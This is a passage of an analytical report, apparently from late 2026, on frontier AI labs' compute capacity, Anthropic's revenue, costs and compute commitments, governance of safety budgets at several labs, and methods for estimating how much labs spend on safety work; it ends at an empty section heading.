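Google's accounts provide some evidence for a large share. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI's total R&D expense that year was about $19 billion, and Google's own chips cost it less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. But the category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google uses its chips for many other things, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos.

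The line between DeepMind's work and the rest of Google's is also unclear. If DeepMind researchers improve the system that ranks advertisements, Google could count the chips they use as either frontier research or ordinary business.

Meta has the same problem on a smaller scale. It had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and used much of this compute to choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab had about half of it (the range is a third to four-fifths), and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented chips.

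There is little evidence for that half. In mid-2025, some analysts thought that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips served recommendations, and Meta had said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. Meta then began hiring AI researchers aggressively and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Even so, its lab would have needed essentially all of the company's working chips to match OpenAI's total, so it probably did not have the most compute.

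### Growth and newer estimates

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Every lab in the table above except SpaceXAI increased its capacity nearly fourfold or more in 2025. Anthropic's increase looks largest, at 5.7-fold, but Epoch AI estimated its 2024 capacity from spending and its 2025 capacity from power. Estimating both from spending and market prices would give growth of about four- to fivefold.

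In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's was growing about threefold a year.

Spending can grow faster or slower than computing capacity because the price of compute changes. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a fourfold rise in spending would normally buy more than four times the compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 280,000 H100e, or $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was paying in 2024.

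Epoch AI had not published a full set of estimates for 2026 by early December, but the spending method gives a rough estimate for Anthropic. Its third-quarter bill annualises to about $39.6 billion, of which $15 billion goes to SpaceX for at least 280,000 H100e. If the remaining $24.6 billion bought capacity at $1.30 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic had about 1.4 million to 2.4 million H100e in total in the middle of the quarter. At the $1.05 rate inferred above, it had about 2.9 million.

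Steady fourfold growth from the end of 2025 would have given about 2.8 million by then, so Anthropic was either paying unusually low prices or growing somewhat more slowly. The bill also includes infrastructure other than rented chips, and accounting for that would lower all these estimates.

In May, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic would then match OpenAI in power, though it is still spending less. If its fourth-quarter bill matches the third, it will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, or 57% of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend. In 2025, it spent 42% as much as OpenAI.

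SpaceXAI's compute is harder to track because SpaceX keeps renting out chips. In mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centres. Anthropic rented part of this, leaving roughly 1.1 million for SpaceX's own lab. The October deal with Google would take away another 280,000, but Epoch AI expected the second Colossus site to grow to about 1.8 million by early 2027.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

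Frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

The central estimates for the five American labs add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total if 16 million were running. If only 12 million were running, their share would be about half, although slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% to 24% of the total. The compute outside the five labs went to cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video generators, and many other uses.

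Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow most of their competitors only if some of these companies keep renting compute to them.

The labs' computing capacity has been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power. That total roughly tripled in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by You, found that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five.

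Such growth can't continue for long after that. Once the labs use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Epoch AI estimates that maintaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling the industry's investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

### The compute that goes into one model

Training compute is the number of individual calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. If a developer does not publish the number, researchers may estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran, one of the methods described in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, but about half of these models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

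Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point publicly that day and acknowledged that disclosing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

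Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total capacity from power and spending, not model size, so this does not mean the estimates are too high. At full theoretical speed, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 hours. At a fifth of that speed, training a model with that many operations would take two and a half days, and the fleet could train almost 150 of them in a year.

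A single model therefore accounts for a small part of a large lab's compute. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives about 16 days on OpenAI's fleet as it stood at the end of 2025, and the fleet had grown since then. Labs use the rest to serve customers, run experiments and train models they never release. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 had gone to experiments rather than final training runs.

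OpenAI may not have used over nine times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra as Anthropic used for its best model. The GPT-6 Astra figure is an outside estimate, and Anthropic has just said that outside estimates of its own models were too high. Anthropic also referred only to "most" of its models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could therefore exceed 10²⁶.

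The definition of training compute is also uncertain. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. But developers may also use one model to write training material for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one, and Epoch AI points out that regulators' definitions often leave such work out. If a lab uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 5 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller one that learns from it, it could report the smaller model's training compute as either 5 × 10²⁵ or 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the definition.

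## Working out what is left after costs, and who decides on it

Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026 on compute, up from 48 cents in the second, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The rest had to cover staff, marketing, the cloud providers' cuts and all other costs. Published figures for what was left range from a profit of $2.5 billion to a loss of $23.3 billion, depending on which costs they include.

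### From revenue to spare money

The table works down from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, in billions of dollars.

| | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −9.9 | 7.1 |
| Staff pay in cash | −0.6 | 6.5 |
| Other running costs | −4.0 | 2.5 (adjusted operating profit) |
| Staff pay in shares | −1.1 | 1.4 |
| Matching employees' donations | −2.0 | −0.6 (operating loss) |
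| Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts | −21.9 | −22.5 |
| Interest, tax and other items | −0.8 | −23.3 (net loss) |

"Other running costs" are the operating expenses left after subtracting the named items. The cloud providers' cuts probably make up a good part of them.

The adjusted operating profit is 15% of revenue. In October, before Anthropic filed its third-quarter accounts, Mowshowitz repeated a Bloomberg report of an 11% margin on revenue of $16.8 billion. The 11% figure understates the adjusted profit by about $0.6 billion.

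The adjusted profit excludes pay in shares and the donation match. Neither took cash out of the company that quarter, so the adjusted figure is the better guide to what Anthropic could have spent on something else. It is less useful for judging whether the business covers its costs, because staff would presumably want higher salaries without the shares, and every new share reduces the existing owners' percentage stake.

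The adjusted figure does count the $5.0 billion that Anthropic paid for compute at short notice. That money bought machines the company needed, though *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it a charge, as if it were a one-off like the donation match. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it expected. It said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than its long-term capacity. A premium of 13% would account for the whole operating loss.

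Cash flow gives about the same result as adjusted profit. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months and $3.9 billion in the first six, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter. If the company kept buying equipment at the first-half pace, it spent about $0.2 billion on that and had roughly $2.4 billion left to spend or save.

### How the measures diverge

The first half of 2026 is an even better example of how much the choice of measure matters. The cash figures and adjusted profit come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

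| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | +$3.93 billion |
| Free cash flow (after buying equipment) | +$3.45 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | +$1.62 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.69 billion |
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion |

Non-cash revaluations made up $72.4 billion of the net loss, according to Rijo. They grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, so a fall in its valuation would have produced an accounting profit but no cash. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of spending. Rubio-Licht attributed the third quarter's $23.3 billion loss largely to computing costs, but those are already included in the operating loss of $0.6 billion. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted into shares, in which case the revaluation charges should mostly disappear from later accounts.

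Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted profit. Advance payments from customers, bills not yet due and interest on the company's savings could all contribute to the gap. The first two only shift money between periods, so it would be unwise to treat the whole $3.93 billion as a recurring surplus.

The half-year total combines an operating loss of $1.67 billion in the first quarter with an operating profit of $0.97 billion in the second, which was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

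Profit and cash may soon diverge in the other direction, with operating profit overstating the money available. Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment in the half-year because it mostly rents, but it has begun to arrange data centres of its own, in some cases buying the chips. If it buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it will spend the cash at once but record a cost of only $2 billion a year.

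By contrast, OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around −122%, according to a report by The Information that Augment cites. That implies a loss of about $7 billion. In the third quarter, its adjusted loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. If the two figures use the same definition, OpenAI lost slightly less per dollar of sales in the third quarter than in the first, but more in total. It also plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, well above the $35 billion or so it is likely to earn.

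Each company chooses its own adjustments, so the adjusted results are not strictly comparable. But different definitions could hardly explain the gap, because Anthropic's unadjusted third-quarter operating result was still about $10 billion better than OpenAI's adjusted one.

OpenAI has not published a balance sheet, so it is harder to tell how much cash it has than how much it loses. By November, it had raised only enough in its latest round to cover about one quarter's loss, though it also had earlier savings.

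### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $630 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they count different contracts. Tully added up seven agreements to reach $630 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included more chip leases and got as much as $750 billion. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same amount a few days earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*. The $750 billion and $900.9 billion figures both describe Anthropic's commitments, so comparing them does not compare Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's commitments will be easier to compare once it publishes a prospectus.

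The timing of the payments matters more than the total. The dates below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and the last column is an average.

| Period | Commitments | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

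The first two rows add up to the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur before the end of 2030. The average after that is low probably because Anthropic hasn't signed most of its contracts for the 2030s yet, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute then.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $213.8 billion of the commitments, or about a quarter of the total at that time, is for arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed dollar amount.

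Many of the firm contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle. Its suppliers also carry some of the risk. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults, which makes the lease easier to finance but doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes.

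Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay for compute. Kahn reported that many of them can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue, about a fifth of the compute payments due in the following year, and some of that revenue will arrive after that year ends. The company has been offering discounts to large customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

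So far, customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Rijo, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. But that figure comes from a period of extraordinary growth, and customers could reduce their use just as quickly if a competitor released a better or cheaper model.

### If growth halves

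Suppose Anthropic plans for its sales to double each year from the $71 billion run rate of September 2026, but they grow by only 50%. Its compute payments stay the same. Its other cash costs were 27% of revenue in the third quarter, and we assume they stay at that share. The table also includes a case with no growth. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Sales double | Sales grow 50% | No growth |
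|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to September 2027 | 102 | 88 | 71 |
| Revenue after other cash costs | 75 | 64 | 52 |
| Compute payments | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Left over | 4 | −7 | −19 |
| Left over in the following year | 32 | −21 | −65 |

Halving the growth rate lowers first-year revenue by only 15% but turns a small surplus into a deficit. In the second year, the two cases differ by over $50 billion. The second-year results use the average payment of $117 billion, which may be too high if payments rise gradually towards 2030.

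Neither growth rate is far-fetched, given how widely Anthropic's monthly growth varied between August and October.

Ortutay (2026) warned in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more soon. On the assumptions above, the $132 billion it held at the end of September would have lasted almost three years with no growth. With the $118 billion it has since raised, its cash and sales would just about cover its commitments until the end of 2030.

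The calculation assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its contracts and that sales don't fall. A lab trying to catch up with a stronger competitor would probably buy extra compute, and its sales might well fall.

Amodei has described the same problem. A lab must order capacity years before it knows what customers will want. If it orders too little, it loses customers, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could meet its obligations if demand disappointed. Even if the forecast behind that plan is accurate, there is about a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome. Anthropic has also signed most of its present contracts since he said this. Its purchase commitments, which exclude leases, grew almost sixfold in the first nine months of 2026, to about $314 billion,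 according to Deutscher.

### Why new revenue turns into compute

A lab that earns more can buy more compute, use it to make a better model, and sell more of that model. This loop tends to absorb new money before anyone can spend it on something else.

Anthropic's accounts show that revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $4.3 billion, equal to 80% of the added revenue. Adjusted profit rose by only about $0.3 billion.

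Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion for R&D. He also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for R&D compute alone, but that is more than the whole compute bill and may be Anthropic's total R&D expense, including salaries.

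These figures place Anthropic much closer to the first of the two hypothetical labs described near the start, the one that makes a lot on its sales and chooses to spend it on future models. Adding the $6.5 billion of R&D compute back to the adjusted profit of $1.6 billion gives about $8 billion, half of the company's revenue for those six months. This is a rough measure of how much money Anthropic had some choice over, though operating profit makes it look as if there was none.

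The later steps of the loop are less certain, because a better model does not always bring in more money. The connection seemed strong in early 2026, when more capable coding agents arrived and Anthropic's sales tripled in about three months. Saving money looks risky to a lab that believes in this connection. If Anthropic saved $5 billion while OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D, OpenAI might have the better model a year later, and Anthropic's customers are free to switch.

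AI that does research strengthens this incentive. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having its models help build their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Each dollar of compute would then buy research labour as well as experiments, so a lab would have no obvious point at which it had enough compute.

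A lab whose money is committed to compute contracts can still support safety research by giving it some of the computing capacity those contracts cover. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill is about $99 million. Reassigning that much capacity to safety research would cost no additional cash, although other researchers or customers would have to do without it. They would lose less if growth slowed and some of the machines stood idle.

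### When investors matter more than customers

Anthropic's adjusted profits, at the third quarter's level, would take about twelve years to add up to what investors gave it in November 2026. That sum is a little larger than the headline figures. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the offering at $81.3 billion, or 980 million shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold some of those shares and received about $2 billion for them. Anthropic's figure of $91.6 billion probably includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. The private sale brought in another $26.0 billion.

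Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money so far. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion. The cash has mainly let it sign contracts that its sales could not yet support, because suppliers are more willing to reserve capacity for a customer with that much in the bank.

OpenAI depends on investors from month to month. If its third-quarter revenue had been 50% higher and its costs the same, it would still have lost almost $6 billion. A new funding round can therefore add more to its budget than a very good quarter of sales. A loss of confidence among investors would force OpenAI to cut spending even while its sales were growing.

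How long investors will keep paying is a matter of judgement. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The size of the November share sale supports this. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, a surprisingly small drop, if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up. But Ortutay reported that several technology companies had recently withdrawn their listings, and investors usually lose confidence in many companies at once.

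The amount a lab could afford to spend on safety is this year's free cash plus its savings and whatever investors would still provide, minus the future payments it has committed to. For Anthropic in late 2026, savings are by far the largest part.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Managers usually draw up a company's budget and directors approve it, while shareholders seldom vote on it. Control over safety spending therefore depends largely on who chooses the directors and what those directors can legally consider.

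Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance these interests protects directors if they spend money on safety that shareholders would rather keep, but it doesn't oblige them to spend any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the public.

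The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so they can outvote all the outside investors combined. Strategic business partners that own Anthropic shares mostly hold non-voting shares, though a partner that also supplies compute can apply pressure in other ways.

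Suppose the trust's directors wanted to move a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute to safety research and the founders objected. The directors could approve the move, since they have the majority, and the founders could not remove them with the 50.1% vote alone. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic in practice until enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

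In practice, safety spending at Anthropic depends mostly on what the founders want, and the trust matters most if they disagree or lose their staff's support. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, but this may reflect the document's audience of investors more than the company's plans.

### Who decides at the other labs

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. Since its restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and replace the company's directors, although it owned only about 26% of the company at the time. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. The company agreed to this condition with Delaware's attorney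 general.

The Foundation has more formal control over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, because it chooses the whole board. It is less independent, though, since nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's and the company's boards after the restructuring. The Foundation can also use its own money to fund safety work outside the company. In 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so how much it can pay depends on the company's success.

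Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have no comparable body. Their parent companies set their budgets, and a few people control the parents. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure and gave up in 2021.

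A rich parent company can pay for safety research regardless of what its lab earns. Alphabet could fund a billion-dollar programme at Google DeepMind with less than one day's revenue. It could also end the programme without explaining why publicly. The lab must compete for money with every other part of the company, and this is harder now that Alphabet spends more on equipment and buildings than its business brings in.

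A parent company can decide how to use its lab's resources. SpaceX, for example, chose to rent out computing capacity that SpaceXAI could have used to train models or test them for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay about $26 billion a year in total for it.

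## Estimating what labs spend on safety

Outsiders usually have to estimate a lab's safety spending from staff counts, shares of compute and grants. Two careful estimates for the same lab can differ several-fold, mostly because they include different activities.

### What counts as safety work

| Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding training methods that stop a model from deceiving its users |
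| Interpretability | Tracing which internal parts of a model produce an answer |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Safeguards against misuse | Running a second model that blocks dangerous requests |
| Security | Preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training |
| Outside grants | Paying a university group to look for flaws in the lab's tests |

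Much of this work also helps a lab sell its models. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that research has both public and for-profit value.

Training a model to follow instructions is probably the hardest case to classify. A model that ignores instructions is dangerous if it controls anything important, but it is also a bad product. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At Anthropic, the same team does both safety and product work. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a group that studies the risks of AI models, trains Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and designs its persona. If five of its researchers spend a month teaching Claude to admit when it can't finish a task, an outsider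 could reasonably count all, half or none of that time as safety work.

Protecting a model's weights raises a similar problem. A thief who copied them could strip out the safeguards, but the weights are also a lab's most valuable trade secret. A lab might spend $150 million on security for commercial reasons alone, then add $100 million because it fears what a hostile government would do with the model. The added $100 million is the best measure of what the lab gives up for safety, but the full $250 million is a better measure of how well it protects the model. Outsiders can rarely estimate the added amount, since they don't know what the lab would have spent otherwise.

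Safeguards can be expensive or almost free, depending on how well engineers design them. Anthropic's first published classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, from early 2025, added about 24% to the cost of running a model. A version from a year later added about 1%. If Anthropic had applied these classifiers to everything it served in the first half of 2026, at a total cost of $2.4 billion, the older version would account for about $460 million of that and the newer one about $24 million. A lab that made this improvement would appear to spend far less on safety while protecting people about as well.

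The table shows how much the choice of definition could matter for an invented lab that spends $10 billion on R&D.

| Activities counted | Amount added | Running total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability testing | $200 million | $200 million | 2.0% |
| Outside grants | $20 million | $220 million | 2.2% |
| Safeguards against misuse | $150 million | $370 million | 3.7% |
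| Security | $250 million | $620 million | 6.2% |
| Training the model to follow instructions and behave well | $600 million | $1,220 million | 12.2% |

The broadest total is six times the narrowest, though the lab's work is the same in every row.

One way to settle hard cases is to ask which mistake would do more harm. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition that regulators could use to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into making models more capable. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the limit, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects. Applied to spending, this approach would mostly put doubtful cases outside safety, making the safety total cautious. They also set aside activities that use little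 compute as too small to matter. That rule suits compute better than money, because a team of well-paid policy researchers uses almost no compute but costs a good deal.

### What the labs disclose

Anthropic has published the most useful figure, an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The estimate covers a single week, so one large training run or safety experiment could have skewed it. It also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as safety.

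Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Nobody outside the company seems to have verified the 6% yet, but Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures. The company expects the numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down together.

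No other large lab seems to have published a comparable share, so for most of them the best available evidence is a count of staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) called safety staffing a "rounding error" next to the money spent on making models more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of that Bloomberg column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had roughly 200 of the safety staff and xAI reportedly had two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

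These counts are rough. Mentat points out that the column does not disclose its method, so nobody knows which jobs it counted as safety roles. A full-time count also misses people who spend part of their week on safety. If 400 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add the equivalent of 40 full-time staff, over a tenth of the total for all four labs. The 3.4% average is also a poor guide to any single lab, since it combines OpenAI's large team with xAI's tiny one.

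Another measure is the share of a lab's published research that is about safety. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and used a Gemini model to classify each by its title as safety research or not. The method is easy to repeat and can show changes over several years. But it counts a short post as much as a project that took a year, and labs have commercial reasons to keep their capabilities research secret. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 40 capabilities projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and two of the capabilities projects. Safety would be 80% of its publications but 20% of its projects.

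Safety ratings do not measure spending, though people sometimes use them as a proxy for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades labs on areas such as governance, risk assessment and transparency. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta could have risen by publishing documents it already had, at almost no cost, so its rise is weak evidence that it spent more.

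### A procedure

1. Write down which activities count. If the hard cases are large, calculate a narrow and a broad total.
2. Count the safety staff, using the lab's statements, its team pages and the author lists of its safety papers. Count part-time work as a fraction of a person.
3. Multiply the count by the yearly cost per person, including pay in shares.
4. Add compute as a range, by multiplying the lab's R&D compute bill by a low and a high guess at the share that safety work uses.
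5. Add the grants that the lab itself makes for outside safety work. Leave out donations by its staff.
6. Divide by a stated total that covers the same months and the same kinds of cost.

Job postings can bring an old staff count up to date. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, so anyone can calculate what share of the advertised jobs were in safety on a given date. But postings show who a lab wants to hire, which can differ a lot from who works there. If a lab has 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees and advertises 30 safety jobs among 400, safety makes up 7.5% of its postings but 5% of its staff. Filling every job would raise the staff share to only 5.4%. A single advertisement can also represent several hires, or none.

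### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in those six months, according to R&D World, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent on ongoing research. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion was almost certainly this total, not R&D compute alone. The table uses $9.74 billion for total R&D spending and the earlier estimate of $6.5 billion for R&D compute.

| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
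|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 80 | 150 | 400 | Assumed, with Olson's count as a rough guide |
| Cost per person for six months | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | Assumed |
| Staff cost | $24 million | $75 million | $400 million | Calculated |
| Safety's share of R&D compute | 3% | 6% | 9% | Central figure from Anthropic's week in July; others assumed |
| Compute cost | $195 million | $390 million | $585 million | Calculated, assuming safety work uses chips of average price |
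| Outside grants | 0 | $10 million | $50 million | Assumed |
| Total | $219 million | $475 million | $1,035 million | Calculated |
| Share of R&D | 2.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% | Calculated |

The cost per person is a plausible guess. Anthropic's pay in cash and shares came to about $1.7 billion in the third quarter. If it had 6,000 employees, which is also an assumption, that would be an annual rate of about $1.1 million each.

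About 5% is the most reasonable single estimate. The low and high totals are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. But a different definition of safety spending could easily move the result outside the central range. For example, if training Claude to behave well took another 5% of R&D compute and Anthropic left it out of its 6%, counting it would add $325 million and raise the share to 8.2%.

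Compute makes up over four-fifths of the central total, so an error in the staff count has a fairly small effect. Doubling the staff to 300 adds $75 million, about the same as raising safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 7.2%. Reports of how many safety researchers a lab employs therefore cover only a small part of its safety spending.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. The same $475 million is 4.9% of Anthropic's R&D spending, 2.9% of its revenue and 2.8% of its operating expenses. A critic who divides by revenue and a company that divides by R&D spending could therefore publish quite different percentages and both be correct.

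The method gives a much less precise estimate for OpenAI. At $1 million each, its 200 or so safety staff cost about $200 million a year. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, around half of it for R&D. If safety work used 2% to 10% of that half, it would add $160 million to $815 million. The total would be about 2% to 5% of OpenAI's $19 billion R&D expense. But the staff count dates from 2026 and the safety share of compute is a guess, so this range can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic devotes more of its budget to safety.

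### How spending can rise while its share falls

A lab can truthfully announce that it increased its safety budget by half even as safety became a much smaller share of its total spending. The new share is the old share multiplied by the growth factor for safety spending and divided by the growth factor for total spending. If safety spending grows 1.5-fold and total spending grows fourfold, a 5% share becomes 5% × 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 1.9%.

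| | Safety spending | Total spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50 million | $1 billion | 5.0% |
| After one year | $75 million | $4 billion | 1.9% |
| After two years | $113 million | $16 billion | 0.7% |

Fourfold annual growth is realistic, given You's finding that Anthropic's compute spending was growing at about that rate. A safety team would find it hard to keep up by hiring, because a group of 100 would need 1,600 people within two years. It could keep up more easily if it received a fixed percentage of the lab's compute, because its allocation would grow with the total.

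Whether the falling share is a problem depends on the kind of safety work. Some safety problems need a certain amount of research whatever the lab's size. For example, a method that reliably detects deception would be just as useful to a lab whose budget had quadrupled. But the need for testing and monitoring grows with the lab's activity. A lab that releases four times as many models and runs four times as many AI agents needs roughly four times as much of both, and a safety budget that had grown by half would leave much of that work undone.

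### The one-third proposal

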